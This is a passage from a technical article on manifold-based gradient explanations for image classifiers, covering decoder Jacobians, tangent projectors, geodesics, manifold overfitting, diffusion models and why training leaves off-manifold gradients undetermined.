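Setting k equal to the intrinsic dimension d can fail even when d is known, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain. The photographs of a car taken from all around it lie on a closed curve, so d = 1, but no continuous encoder can give every point of a closed curve a different single number. An encoder that gave each photograph its own number would have to cut the curve somewhere, and photographs on either side of the cut would get very different codes. Two latent numbers are enough for this curve, because a closed curve fits in a plane. In general, 2d + 1 numbers are enough to represent any d-dimensional manifold without cutting it or making it cross itself.

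A VAE can learn to ignore extra latent numbers. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe a theorem by Dai and Wipf for manifolds that can be smoothly flattened into d-dimensional space. If k is at least d and γ shrinks towards zero, an ideally trained VAE reconstructs every image on the manifold perfectly using only d latent numbers. The other k − d numbers become noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the decoder ignores them. The toy calculation gave the same result for a latent number that had no effect. The theorem assumes unlimited data, arbitrarily flexible networks and perfect optimization, so real decoders may only come close to ignoring the extra numbers.

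### The decoder as a curved surface

The decoder's Jacobian J has D rows and k columns. Column j contains the rate at which each pixel changes with the j-th latent number. For the toy decoder at z = (1, 0), the columns are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0), where the 2 is the derivative of z₁² at z₁ = 1.

If the code changes by a small amount δ, the image changes by approximately Jδ. J has full rank, k, if no column is a linear combination of the others. Different small changes to the code then change the image in different ways, so the images decoded from codes near z form a curved copy of a small patch of latent space, with k independent directions. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) uses this to show that the outputs of a smooth decoder form a k-dimensional manifold if J has full rank at every code. The manifold may cross itself, however. An image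 at a crossing has more than one code and more than one set of tangent directions, so P depends on which code the encoder outputs.

The toy decoder's Jacobian has full rank everywhere, since its columns at any code are (1, 0, 2z₁) and (0, 1, 0). If the decoder were (z₁², z₂, z₁⁴) instead, the first column would be (2z₁, 0, 4z₁³), which is zero at z₁ = 0. The sheet would have an edge there, because z₁² cannot be negative, and the Jacobian would give only one of the two tangent directions.

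It is impossible to compute the rank at every possible code, so Shao and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee full rank. The activation function, which each layer applies to its outputs, must be smooth and monotonic, and each weight matrix must have the highest rank its shape allows. A developer can choose the activation function in advance and check the matrices after training. The widely used ReLU function fails the first condition because it has a kink at zero and is flat for negative inputs. Shao and colleagues instead used ELU, which has a continuous first derivative.

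A full-rank decoder with k = 32 produces a 32-dimensional surface whether the images have dimension d = 10 or d = 100, so we can't infer the dimension of the data from the decoder's rank.

### Reading off the tangent directions

The columns of J are tangent directions, but they usually have different lengths and are not at right angles to each other. The singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ, fixes both problems. It finds perpendicular directions in latent space that the decoder maps to perpendicular directions in image space. The left-singular vectors u₁, u₂, … are these image directions, scaled to length 1, and the singular values in Σ measure how far the image moves per unit step in latent space. Anders and colleagues used the decomposition to construct the projector:

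1. Encode the image x and compute J at its code.
2. Decompose J into UΣVᵀ.
3. Keep the left-singular vectors with the d largest singular values.
4. Add up their outer products: P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_d u_dᵀ.

For the toy decoder, the columns of J are already perpendicular. Dividing them by their lengths gives u₁ = (1, 0, 2)/√5, with singular value √5, and u₂ = (0, 1, 0), with singular value 1. Their outer products add up to

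| P | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel 1** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Pixel 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Pixel 3** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

This matrix leaves the tangent direction (1, 0, 2) unchanged and maps the normal direction (2, 0, −1) to zero. As with the two-pixel images earlier, classifiers that give the same scores on the manifold have the same projected gradient there. For example, the scores x₃ and x₁² have gradients (0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0) at (1, 0, 1), and P maps both to (0.4, 0, 0.8).

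Step 3 matters when k is larger than d. Suppose the toy decoder had a third latent number that barely affected its output, adding a column (0, 0, 0.01) to J. J would then have rank 3, and keeping all three singular vectors would make P the identity matrix, which removes nothing. But the smallest singular value would be only about 0.004, and dropping its vector would give almost the same P as before. The cut-off is easiest to choose in a VAE, because the KL term keeps the latent numbers on similar scales. In a plain autoencoder, a singular value may be small only because one latent number has a large scale.

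Anders and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true tangent directions if the autoencoder reconstructs every image on the data manifold perfectly and the decoder produces only images on that manifold. If the encoder is also differentiable, the first condition implies that when x moves slightly in a tangent direction, its reconstruction moves in the same way. Since the reconstruction can only move in combinations of the columns of J, these combinations must include every tangent direction. The second condition ensures that they include nothing else. Real autoencoders meet neither condition exactly. For these, Anders and colleagues consider the leading singular vectors a reasonable approximation but have no proof.

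They trained a separate autoencoder for each class of CIFAR-10 and chose the number of singular vectors by checking how well the tangent directions could reconstruct the images. The computation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Much of that time went to computing J, because standard backpropagation needs a separate pass for each of the 3,072 pixel values. They note that forward-mode differentiation would be faster because it needs only one pass per latent number. Their autoencoder was a VQ-VAE, a relative of the VAE that rounds parts of the code to the nearest entries in a learned list. It does not use the normally distributed noise described above, so the arguments about overlapping clouds do not apply to their experiment.

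### Fitting a plane to the nearest neighbours

Tangent directions can also be estimated from the data without a decoder. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, Anders and colleagues found each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. They then fitted the d-dimensional plane, with d = 30, that had the smallest total squared distance to the image and its neighbours. If q₁, …, q_d are perpendicular unit vectors along this plane, the projection matrix is P = q₁q₁ᵀ + … + q_d q_dᵀ.

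The plane is accurate only if the neighbours are close. Around the toy image (1, 0, 1), neighbours with z₁ = 0.9 and z₁ = 1.1 are (0.9, 0, 0.81) and (1.1, 0, 1.21). The line between them has the direction (0.2, 0, 0.4), which matches the tangent direction (1, 0, 2). If the nearest image along the trough's cross-section were instead (−1, 0, 1), on the opposite wall, the fitted plane would cut horizontally across the trough, about 63 degrees from the true tangent plane.

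Anders and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 photographs too sparse for this method, because an image's nearest neighbours were different pictures rather than slightly deformed versions of it. A decoder can still produce tangent directions for such an image, because it has learned from all the images how objects tend to vary. But it is harder to check whether it has learned this correctly for that image, since there are no close neighbours to compare with.

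### Distances in latent space

The Jacobian also relates distances between codes to distances between images. A small step δ in latent space moves the image by Jδ, whose squared length is δᵀMδ, where M is the k × k matrix JᵀJ. M changes smoothly from one code to the next, and when J has full rank it is also positive definite, so it defines a Riemannian metric.

The toy decoder has M = diag(1 + 4z₁², 1), so a step of fixed size along z₁ moves the image farther as the walls of the trough get steeper. At z = (1, 0), M = diag(5, 1), and a step of 0.1 along z₁ moves the image by √5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.22, while the same step along z₂ moves it by 0.1. The metric M also gives a second formula for the projector, P = JM⁻¹Jᵀ, which matches the projector from the singular value decomposition when the decomposition keeps all k vectors.

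To measure a longer path c(t) through latent space, with t running from 0 to 1, one adds up the lengths of its small steps:

Length = ∫₀¹ √(c′(t)ᵀ M(c(t)) c′(t)) dt.

A geodesic is the shortest path between two codes under this measure. The decoder maps this path to the shortest one along the learned manifold between the two corresponding images. Strictly, a geodesic only has to be shortest between nearby points on it, so two places on either side of a hill, for example, may have several geodesics between them.

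In the toy example, there are three natural ways to get from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the images with codes (0, 0) and (1, 1):

- The straight line through pixel space has length √3 = 1.732. Its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is not on the sheet, where a first pixel of 0.5 requires a third pixel of 0.25.
- The straight line through latent space stays on the sheet after decoding, and its decoded length is 1.798.
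- The geodesic also stays on the sheet, with length 1.785. Halfway along, its code is about (0.61, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

For a neural decoder, researchers have to find geodesics numerically. Shao and colleagues start with a sequence of codes along a straight line in latent space, hold the two ends fixed and adjust the others to minimize the sum of squared distances between successive decoded images. This method requires only first derivatives. They tested it on a VAE with k = 2, trained on 50,000 points from a saddle-shaped surface, where the geodesic between two chosen points was about 35% shorter than the decoded straight line. For photographs of faces and house numbers, with k = 32, the geodesics were only slightly shorter than the decoded lines. Shao and colleagues concluded that these learned manifolds are bent but have very little intrinsic curvature, like a rolled-up sheet of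 paper. They tested only one VAE architecture on real images, and warned that others might behave differently.

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, found a much larger effect. They clustered the codes of MNIST digits, first with straight-line distances and then geodesic distances, and scored how well the clusters matched the true digits. Geodesic distances raised the score from 77.6% to 94.3% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 77.8% to 89.5% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 64.9% to 81.1% for 5, 6 and 9.

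A difference in the metric probably explains much of the contrast. The decoder of Arvanitidis and colleagues outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel, and their metric is M = JᵀJ + SᵀS, where S is the Jacobian of the standard deviations. The SᵀS term can make paths long where the decoder's uncertainty changes quickly, such as at the edge of a gap between two digits, so geodesics tend to stay near the data. Ordinary networks do not reliably produce this effect because their uncertainty estimates are arbitrary in regions without training codes, so Arvanitidis and colleagues used a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training codes. With JᵀJ alone, a geodesic stays on the learned manifold but may cross parts that correspond to no real images. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) later used geodesics of the JᵀJ metric as paths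 for Integrated Gradients.

All of these lengths depend on squared differences between pixels, which Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) consider a poor match for human perception. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, they replace JᵀJ with JᵀGJ, where the matrix G sets how much each change to the image counts. The choice of G also affects which directions are normal to the manifold, because it determines which directions are at right angles. If squared differences in the toy image's third pixel counted a quarter as much as those in the other pixels, the tangent directions would stay the same, but the normal direction would be (1, 0, −2) instead of (2, 0, −1). P would then remove a different part of an image change.

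## Where the learned manifold departs from the data

Anders and colleagues prove that the decoder's Jacobian gives the true tangent directions if the autoencoder reconstructs images perfectly and its decoder produces only realistic images. The first condition fails if the autoencoder has too few latent dimensions or blurs fine detail, and the second fails if it fills the gaps between classes or decodes latent codes unlike any from training. Even an autoencoder that met both conditions could misrepresent how common each kind of image is.

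### Choosing the latent dimension

A developer has to set k before training, and setting it below d leaves out some tangent directions. With a single latent number, the toy decoder from the previous section could produce only a curve on its two-dimensional sheet, such as (z₁, 0, z₁²). P would then remove everything the classifier computes from the second pixel.

When an autoencoder has too few latent dimensions to reproduce every variation in the data, the squared error determines which ones it keeps. In an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.1 in overall brightness adds about 500 to the squared error if the decoder ignores it. A nodule of 14 by 14 pixels that differs from its surroundings by 0.1 adds about 2. The decoder will therefore reproduce the overall brightness and omit the nodule, so the explanation will omit the nodule too.

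A large k causes the opposite problem. P preserves about √(k/D) of a random vector's length, which is 0.1 for the digit images of Bordt and colleagues and 0.22 for their CIFAR-10 autoencoder (k = 144, D = 3,072). If k = D and J has full rank, P is the identity matrix, so the restriction to the manifold has no effect.

Avoiding both problems is hard with photographs. Bordt and colleagues note that the models that generate realistic samples need k close to D. Hierarchical VAEs, which arrange their latent numbers in several layers, are one example. Keeping only the largest singular values of J would reduce the number of tangent directions, but the developer would then have to choose that number by hand.

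Bordt and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the data. For the digits, they decoded random codes into a new dataset, labelled it with an auxiliary classifier, and trained the classifier under study on the result. For CIFAR-10, they trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the photographs, keeping the original labels. In both cases the images lie on the decoder's surface by construction. This allows a clean experiment on attributions, but it doesn't show how well such a surface fits the original photographs, which matters to anyone whose classifier was trained on them.

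### Invented images between the classes

If the real classes are separate, a continuous decoder must also produce images in the gaps between them, as Brown and colleagues argued. Suppose an image has one pixel, with value −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and the decoder is g(z) = tanh(10z). About 12% of random codes then decode to values between −0.9 and 0.9, which belong to neither class. The decoder tanh(100z) reduces this to about 1%, but its slope at z = 0 is 100 instead of 10, and only an infinitely steep decoder would produce no such images.

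Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, turned this trade-off into a bound. Let L be the farthest the image can move per unit step in latent space, and let two equally common classes lie a distance Δ apart. Codes for different classes must then be at least Δ/L apart, which leaves a strip of latent space between them. If the decoder produces both classes equally often, the share α of its images that lie on the data manifold satisfies

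α + (Δ / (L√(2π))) exp(−½ [Φ⁻¹(α/2)]²) ≤ 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Δ = L, α is at most about 0.64, so at least 36% of the decoded images are unrealistic. Tanielian and colleagues also show that, under a symmetry assumption, the bound falls towards zero as the number of classes grows. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a classifier that tries to tell its images from real ones. But the proof requires only normally distributed codes and a limit on the generator's steepness, so it also covers the images g(z) that a VAE decodes from random codes.

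A generator can avoid some of the gaps by leaving out all or part of a class. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes this trade-off and adds that the usual methods for stabilizing training discourage the steep functions that would narrow the gaps.

Tanielian and colleagues found that the Jacobian is largest in the gaps, which is a problem for explanations. If P keeps the directions with the largest singular values, then near a gap it will tend to keep the direction that crosses the gap. A gradient pointing from a 4 towards something half 4 and half 9 would then count as a realistic change. Tanielian and colleagues also found that discarding samples with a large Jacobian improved the remaining set. An explanation method could partly remedy the problem by flagging codes with a large Jacobian.

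Training one decoder per class, as Anders and colleagues did for CIFAR-10, removes the parts of the learned manifold that connect different classes, but it can also make the attribution blank. Suppose each image has two pixels, x₁, which varies freely in both classes, and x₂, which is 0 in one class and 1 in the other. The classifier f(x) = x₂ separates the classes perfectly and has gradient (0, 1). Each class lies on a line with tangent direction (1, 0), so projecting the gradient onto that line gives P∇f = (0, 0). The attribution is blank because the only pixel that distinguishes the classes doesn't vary within either of them.

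### Why reconstructions lose detail

Blur comes from the squared error in the reconstruction term. Suppose two photographs of striped cloth share a code, and one pixel is 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. If the decoder outputs 0.4, the squared error is 0 for the first photograph and 0.04 for the second, or 0.02 on average. If it outputs 0.5, the error is 0.01 for both. The best output is therefore a grey that matches neither photograph. In general, the squared error is smallest when the decoder outputs the average of all the images that could have produced the code, which erases fine texture.

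The KL term makes this worse because it penalizes the encoder for giving the two photographs clearly different codes. With a linear decoder, the best VAE encodes a direction in pixel space only if λ, the variance of the images along that direction, is greater than γ, the assumed noise variance in each pixel. In a β-VAE, λ must exceed βγ.

With γ = 0.05, a texture that typically changes 100 pixels by 0.02 each has λ = 100 × 0.02² = 0.04, so the VAE does not encode it. The same change across all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has λ = 0.31, so the VAE encodes it. Raising k would not make the VAE encode the texture, because the decoder would not use the extra latent number either.

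Lowering γ would improve reconstructions, because it gives the squared error more weight relative to the KL term. Dai and Wipf's theorem says that reconstructions can become perfect as γ shrinks to zero. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report that Dai and Wipf also proved that, for any γ, some smaller value improves the best achievable value of the objective. An ideal VAE that learns γ should therefore drive it towards zero, but real networks stop short of this.

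P then removes the classifier's response to the lost texture. Comparing the classifier's score for the image, f(x), with its score for the reconstruction, f(g(z)), may show that the lost texture affected the prediction.

### Tangent directions without data

A decoder returns an image and a Jacobian for any k numbers, including codes far from those of the training images. Suppose the toy decoder's training images all had z₁ between −1 and 1. A neural network could learn the curve z₁² well in that range, but beyond z₁ = 1 a network with ReLU activations eventually continues in a straight line, say with slope 2. At the code (2, 0) it would produce the image (2, 0, 3) and the tangent direction (1, 0, 2), while the true sheet has the image (2, 0, 4) and the direction (1, 0, 4). The two directions differ by about 12.5 degrees. Inspecting P would not reveal the error, because P is still a projector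 onto two perpendicular directions.

The reconstruction error can also mislead. If the encoder copies the first two pixels, the autoencoder reconstructs the unrealistic image (2, 0, 3) perfectly but makes an error of 1 on the realistic image (2, 0, 4). Users are most likely to encounter this problem with unusual images, such as an X-ray from a different type of scanner. An explanation may be especially valuable for such images.

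The KL term reduces the problem by drawing the training codes together, but it does not guarantee that they cover every region. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that if reconstructions are perfect, the decoder and the set of codes for real images jointly determine the data manifold. A second generative model, trained on the codes, can estimate that set. An explanation method could then withhold its tangent directions for a code in a region to which the second model assigns very little probability.

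### The right surface with the wrong probabilities

A generative model can find the data manifold and still be wrong about which images on it are common. A small example shows why. Suppose the data points lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with positions x₁ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We fit a two-dimensional normal distribution centred at the origin, with standard deviation s along the line and w across it. Its average log density at the data points is

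−ln(2π) − ln s − 1/(2s²) − ln w.

The last term grows without limit as w shrinks, whatever the value of s:

| Width across the line, w | s = 1 (correct) | s = 3 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | 2.27 | 1.61 |
| 0.001 | 4.57 | 3.92 |

For a fixed w, the correct s is better by 0.65, but halving w gains ln 2 = 0.69, which outweighs the loss from a wrong s. With images, the model can become thinner in every normal direction at once. For the digits, with D = 1,024 and d = 10, halving the width in all 1,014 normal directions adds about 703 to the log density of each image, which would outweigh most mistakes about the distribution along the manifold.

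A generative model can assign high likelihood to the data after learning the manifold but not the distribution on it. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) calls this manifold overfitting. It proves that for any smooth distribution on the manifold, right or wrong, there is a sequence of D-dimensional densities that approaches that distribution while growing to infinity at every point of the manifold. High likelihood is therefore no evidence that the model has learned the right distribution. Testing the likelihood of held-out images does not reveal the error, because they lie on the same manifold.

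A VAE is vulnerable even though its codes have only k numbers, because its probability model adds noise of variance γ to every pixel of the decoded image. This noise spreads the density over all D dimensions, and √γ plays the role of w. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a VAE on data with only two values, −1 (30% of the data) and 1 (70%). When they rounded its outputs to the nearer value, only 53% were 1. In further experiments, adding a little noise to the training data did not solve the problem, because the density of the noisy data still peaks sharply around the manifold.

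Manifold overfitting need not harm P, because the tangent directions depend on the surface's shape, not on how often each image occurs. But it harms explanations that average over typical images or search for probable ones. If 70% of a hospital's X-rays are healthy but only 53% of the model's generated images are, an average over the generated images gives healthy X-rays too little weight.

As a remedy, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues propose training an autoencoder, then freezing it and fitting a density to the codes. They prove that this recovers the true distribution, given enough data and capacity, if k = d and the reconstructions are perfect. The codes then fill all k dimensions of their space, so there is no unused direction in which the density could become thin. But the two conditions may conflict. For photographs taken all around a car, d = 1, but perfect reconstruction requires k =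 2.

### Flows, diffusion models and latent diffusion

Other generative models avoid some of these failures, but they do not all provide a k-dimensional surface.

| Model | What it learns | Where tangent directions could come from | Main weakness for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | A k-dimensional surface | The decoder's Jacobian | Loses fine detail |
| Normalizing flow | An invertible map of pixel space and a density | The largest singular values of a D × D Jacobian | No natural cut-off |
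| Diffusion model | A score at each noise level | Directions in which the score is weak | No decoder from k numbers to images |
| Latent diffusion model | A k-dimensional surface and a score for its codes | The decoder's Jacobian, narrowed by the score | Cannot restore detail the autoencoder lost |

A normalizing flow uses an invertible network to transform D random numbers into D pixel values, so in theory it can reconstruct any image exactly. But its Jacobian has D independent columns, and keeping them all makes P the identity. One variant, the principal component flow, aligns the latent numbers with the directions of greatest and least variation, and treats the directions of least variation as normal to the manifold.

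Standard flows are also prone to manifold overfitting, because training maximizes their likelihood in all D dimensions. As the density concentrates around a thin manifold, the map must shrink some directions almost to zero, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite evidence that trained flows can fail to be invertible in practice. An injective flow starts from only k numbers, so its output is again a k-dimensional surface, and injectivity prevents that surface from crossing itself. However, the developer must again choose k, and the surface is still connected.

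A diffusion model has no surface that one can differentiate. It learns the score at each noise level σ, which is the gradient of ln p_σ, where p_σ is the density of the noisy images. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show what the score contains when σ is small. If the data lie on a smooth, closed manifold, then near it

ln p_σ(x) = −dist(x)²/(2σ²) + ln p(x̂) + H(x) + c_σ + o(1).

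Here dist(x) is the distance from x to the manifold, x̂ is the nearest point on it, and p is the density of the data along the manifold. H depends on curvature, c_σ is the same for every x, and o(1) stands for terms that vanish as σ goes to 0. Only the first term, which describes the manifold's shape, has the factor 1/σ².

In the example of points on a line, suppose σ = 0.01 and the point is (1, 0.02), slightly off the line. The score across the line is −0.02/0.01² = −200, while the score along it, which carries the information about density, is about −1. An error of 5 in the score across the line would shift the line's apparent position by only 5 × 0.01² = 0.0005, but the same error in the score along the line would overwhelm the information about density.

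Li and colleagues prove that generated images concentrate on the manifold if the score error grows more slowly than 1/σ². Their proof that the model recovers the density requires the error to shrink to zero. They also trained a network on points from an ellipse. Even in this simple case, sampling with the learned score at σ = 0.01 gave a distribution along the curve that differed substantially from that of the data.

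One proposal removes the density's influence by multiplying the score by σ^α, with α between 0 and 2. As σ shrinks, the density term then vanishes, while the distance term still grows. If the score is accurate enough for the chosen α, the samples spread evenly over the manifold. This could help an explanation method that has to cover all realistic images, but not one that depends on how common each image is.

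The theorem supports using diffusion models to find the manifold, but a learned surface can be close to the manifold and still have inaccurate tangent directions. For example, a surface that ripples by 0.0005 around the line, with one ripple every 0.003, stays very close to it yet tilts by up to 46 degrees. The theorem also assumes a limit on the largest score error anywhere in a region, while training minimizes an average error. Li and colleagues do not track how errors accumulate over the many steps of generating an image.

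Latent diffusion applies the two-step remedy, with a diffusion model as the second step. The decoder provides a k-dimensional surface, and the score in latent space indicates which parts of it real images occupy. This information addresses both the invented images between classes and the regions without data. Choosing k too large also does less harm, because the diffusion model can learn that the codes lie on a lower-dimensional set inside the latent space. An explanation method could find that set's tangent directions from the score and use J to convert them into image changes.

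Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues compared diffusion in latent space (k = 256) and pixel space (D = 3,072) on CIFAR-10. Near the end of generation, the average squared score per dimension was much more stable in latent space. But at this k, with P computed from the decoder alone, a random direction would still keep about 29% of its length when projected by P.

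## What training leaves undetermined away from the data

Even with a perfect decoder, projecting a gradient onto the tangent directions is justified only if the normal part is an accident of training. The argument for staying on the manifold assumes that training determines the classifier's behaviour only on and near the manifold, and that an explanation should depend only on what training determined. The first assumption is about how networks learn, and in simple cases we can check it by following the weights through training.

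### Weights that no image changes

A linear classifier has the score f(x) = wᵀx, so its gradient with respect to x is the weight vector w. Gradient descent starts from random weights and updates them to reduce the error on the training images. For an image x with loss ℓ(wᵀx), each update adds −ηℓ′(wᵀx)x to w, where η is the learning rate. Since each update is a multiple of a training image, the total change in w is a weighted sum of training images. If all the images lie in a d-dimensional subspace, the change lies there too, and the part of w perpendicular to the subspace keeps its initial random value.

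If the correct score for the two-pixel images from earlier, whose pixels are always equal, is the pixels' shared value, then any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Training adds multiples of (1, 1) to the initial weights until they add up to 1. If it starts from (0.5, −0.5), it ends at (1, 0), and if it starts from (2.5, −2.5), it ends at (3, −2). How the weights divide importance between the pixels therefore depends only on the random starting point.

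Weight decay, a common addition to training, changes this by multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is a small constant. Training on the images keeps restoring the tangent part of w but not the normal part, which after T steps has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of its initial length. With enough steps, both starting points lead to weights close to (0.5, 0.5).

This reasoning needs directions at right angles to every image, a stricter condition than being normal to the manifold at one image. On the curved sheet of images (z₁, z₂, z₁²), the normal direction at (1, 0, 1) is (2, 0, −1). The image (0.5, 0, 0.25) lies on the same sheet but has a component along that direction, so training on it changes the weights there. Three suitable images determine all three weights of a linear classifier. In real collections, most of the variance lies in a flat subspace, and the images vary only slightly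 in the remaining directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that a subspace of 153 dimensions holds 95% of the variance in MNIST, and one of 216 dimensions does so for CIFAR-10. Both numbers are far larger than most estimates of d but far smaller than D.

### Faint variation and unfinished training

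*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) analyses how faint variation across a subspace affects the weights of a linear model. Suppose the images vary by about 1 along the subspace and by random noise of size σ across it. With N training images, the best-fitting normal weights are of the order of 1/(σ√N). For σ = 0.01 and N = 50,000, this is about 0.45, times a constant that depends on the task and is small if the correct score is nearly linear. The noise therefore keeps the normal weights near zero only if N is much larger than 1/σ², which is 10,000 here. With fewer images, the model uses the noise to fit the part of the score that it can't fit from the variation along the subspace.

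Gradient descent also approaches these values very slowly. It corrects a normal weight at a rate proportional to σ², so with σ = 0.01 a normal weight takes roughly 10,000 times as long as a tangent weight. Most training runs would stop well before then, leaving the normal weight as a mixture of its initial value and fitted noise.

Longer training would determine some of what seems undetermined. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, argue that ordinary training converges poorly in directions of low variance, and that this makes classifiers sensitive to tiny changes in the image. Their classifiers became far more robust when trained for much longer, or with second-order methods, which correct for differences in how fast training converges in each direction. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*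 (2016) describes the same indeterminacy geometrically. The boundary between two classes can tilt along a direction of low variance without losing accuracy, and strong regularization (a penalty on large weights, such as weight decay) removes the tilt.

### Networks with hidden layers

The first layer of a neural network also multiplies the image by weights, so the argument about linear classifiers carries over to it. Melamed and colleagues used this to bound the gradient of a two-layer network with m hidden units and ReLU activations. They trained the first layer, kept the second fixed, and assumed that the data lie in a flat subspace of dimension d. If a of the hidden units are active at an image x after training, the normal part of the gradient satisfies

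√(a(D − d)/(2mD)) ≤ ‖(I − P)∇f(x)‖ ≤ √(2a(D − d)/(mD)).

Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−(D−d)/16) over the random initial weights. The bounds depend on the task only through the number of active units, because training leaves each unit's normal weights at their random initial values.

For D = 784 and d = 32, with half the units active, the normal part of the gradient has a length between 0.49 and 0.98. If the pixel values are around 1, the image has a length of about 28. Moving it 2 units in the direction of the normal gradient would then change the score by about one to two, to first order. Accuracy on new images does not measure this sensitivity. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that, for two-layer ReLU networks, the gap between D and d makes a network more sensitive in normal directions but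 does not affect how well it generalizes to new data from the manifold.

Smaller initial weights shrink the normal gradient in proportion. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST images onto a 32-dimensional subspace and found that a three-layer network with smaller initial weights in its first layer tolerated larger changes off the subspace, while its tolerance along the subspace was almost the same. Weight decay multiplies the upper bound by (1 − ηλ)^T, as in the linear case. Its effect can be large at ordinary settings. Anders and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with η = 0.05, λ = 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, which makes the steps effectively ten times larger. At that rate, weights that the images do not affect shrink to a tenth of their initial size in about 9,200 steps.

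For deeper ReLU networks, He and colleagues prove that training without weight decay never changes the first-layer weights in directions absent from the data, while a suitable amount of weight decay shrinks those weights to zero. They illustrate this with an MNIST network that was 98.14% accurate. When they altered its first-layer weights along the direction in which the images vary least, the network's score for an image of a 2 stayed the same until they also moved the image in that direction.

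The later layers still change, however, and they determine how the frozen weights combine. He et al. traced this exactly in deep networks without activation functions. If the initial tangent weights are larger than the task requires, training also shrinks the normal part of the gradient, and if they are too small, training enlarges it. So the size of the normal part can depend on training even when no image varies in that direction.

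All these proofs concern flat data. Melamed and colleagues leave open what gradient descent does in the normal directions of a curved manifold.

### Equal scores, different gradients

Anders and colleagues approach curved manifolds from the other side, by asking which classifiers are compatible with the data, whatever method produced them. Their theorem starts with a smooth score f whose derivatives are bounded and a data manifold of dimension d. Choose any attribution map h(x) for the images on the manifold. Then there is another smooth function f̃ with two properties at every point of the manifold:

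- Its score is the same, f̃(x) = f(x).
- Its gradient is close to the chosen map, with (1/D) Σ (∂f̃/∂xᵢ − hᵢ)² ≤ d/D, once both maps are scaled so that their entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

The two functions have identical errors on any training or test set drawn from the manifold. For the generated digits with d = 10 and D = 1,024, the bound is about 0.01, so the data constrain only about 1% of the gradient map.

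The sheet of images (z₁, z₂, z₁²) shows where the freedom comes from. The quantity x₃ − x₁² is zero for every image on it, so f and f + c(x₃ − x₁²) give all of them the same score for any number c. At (1, 0, 1), the two gradients differ by c(−2, 0, 1), which is normal to the sheet and as long as we like. The general proof constructs such a term for any manifold:

1. Around each point of the manifold, choose coordinates of which d run along the manifold and D − d measure the displacement from it. The latter, y₁, y₂ and so on, are zero on the manifold.
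2. In each neighbourhood, extend f off the manifold by adding the terms vᵢyᵢ, where vᵢ is the desired derivative in the i-th normal direction. The terms vanish on the manifold, but their derivatives do not.
3. Join the neighbourhoods by averaging their functions with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. The functions agree on the manifold, and the derivatives of the weights add up to zero, so the averaging changes neither the scores nor the gradients there.
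4. Compare the result with h. The D − d normal entries match exactly, and each of the d tangent entries is off by at most 1, so the mean squared difference is at most d/D.

The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold that includes its own limit points, and that the desired normal derivatives vary smoothly from image to image. Faint noise in every pixel breaks the first condition, and, as in the linear case, enough noisy images would restrict f̃ off the manifold too. More importantly, f̃ may be any smooth function, including one that a given network architecture may be unable to represent or that training may never find. The theorem therefore shows only that the data permit arbitrary normal gradients, not that ordinary training produces them.

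The ratio d/D gives the share of directions that the data constrain, not the share of the gradient's length. The limit of 0.5 applies to the coordinates in step 1, which differ from the pixels. A gradient of 0.5 at each of 1,024 pixels has length 16. If it pointed along a single tangent direction, its component in that direction would be 16, and the data would determine all of it. One would have to measure a real classifier's gradient to find how much of it lies in the constrained 1% of directions.

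Anders and colleagues confirmed the theorem's prediction on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by obtaining pairs of networks with nearly the same outputs but structurally different explanation maps.

Ordinary training also produces models that disagree. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compared models that differed only in random choices made during training. On German Credit, a dataset for predicting credit risk, models of similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of the five most important features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studied SHAP, a widely used attribution method that relies on random sampling. On two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the attributions more than rerunning SHAP did, but on two larger ones it changed them less. These results fit the theory, but they come from tabular data instead of images, and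 retraining on little data also changes what a model does on the manifold.

### The lending example

Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank that decides on loans from an applicant's gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and income, scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. Gender can change the score by 1.8 and income by at most 0.1, so the bank discriminates heavily against women, and the gradient shows this.

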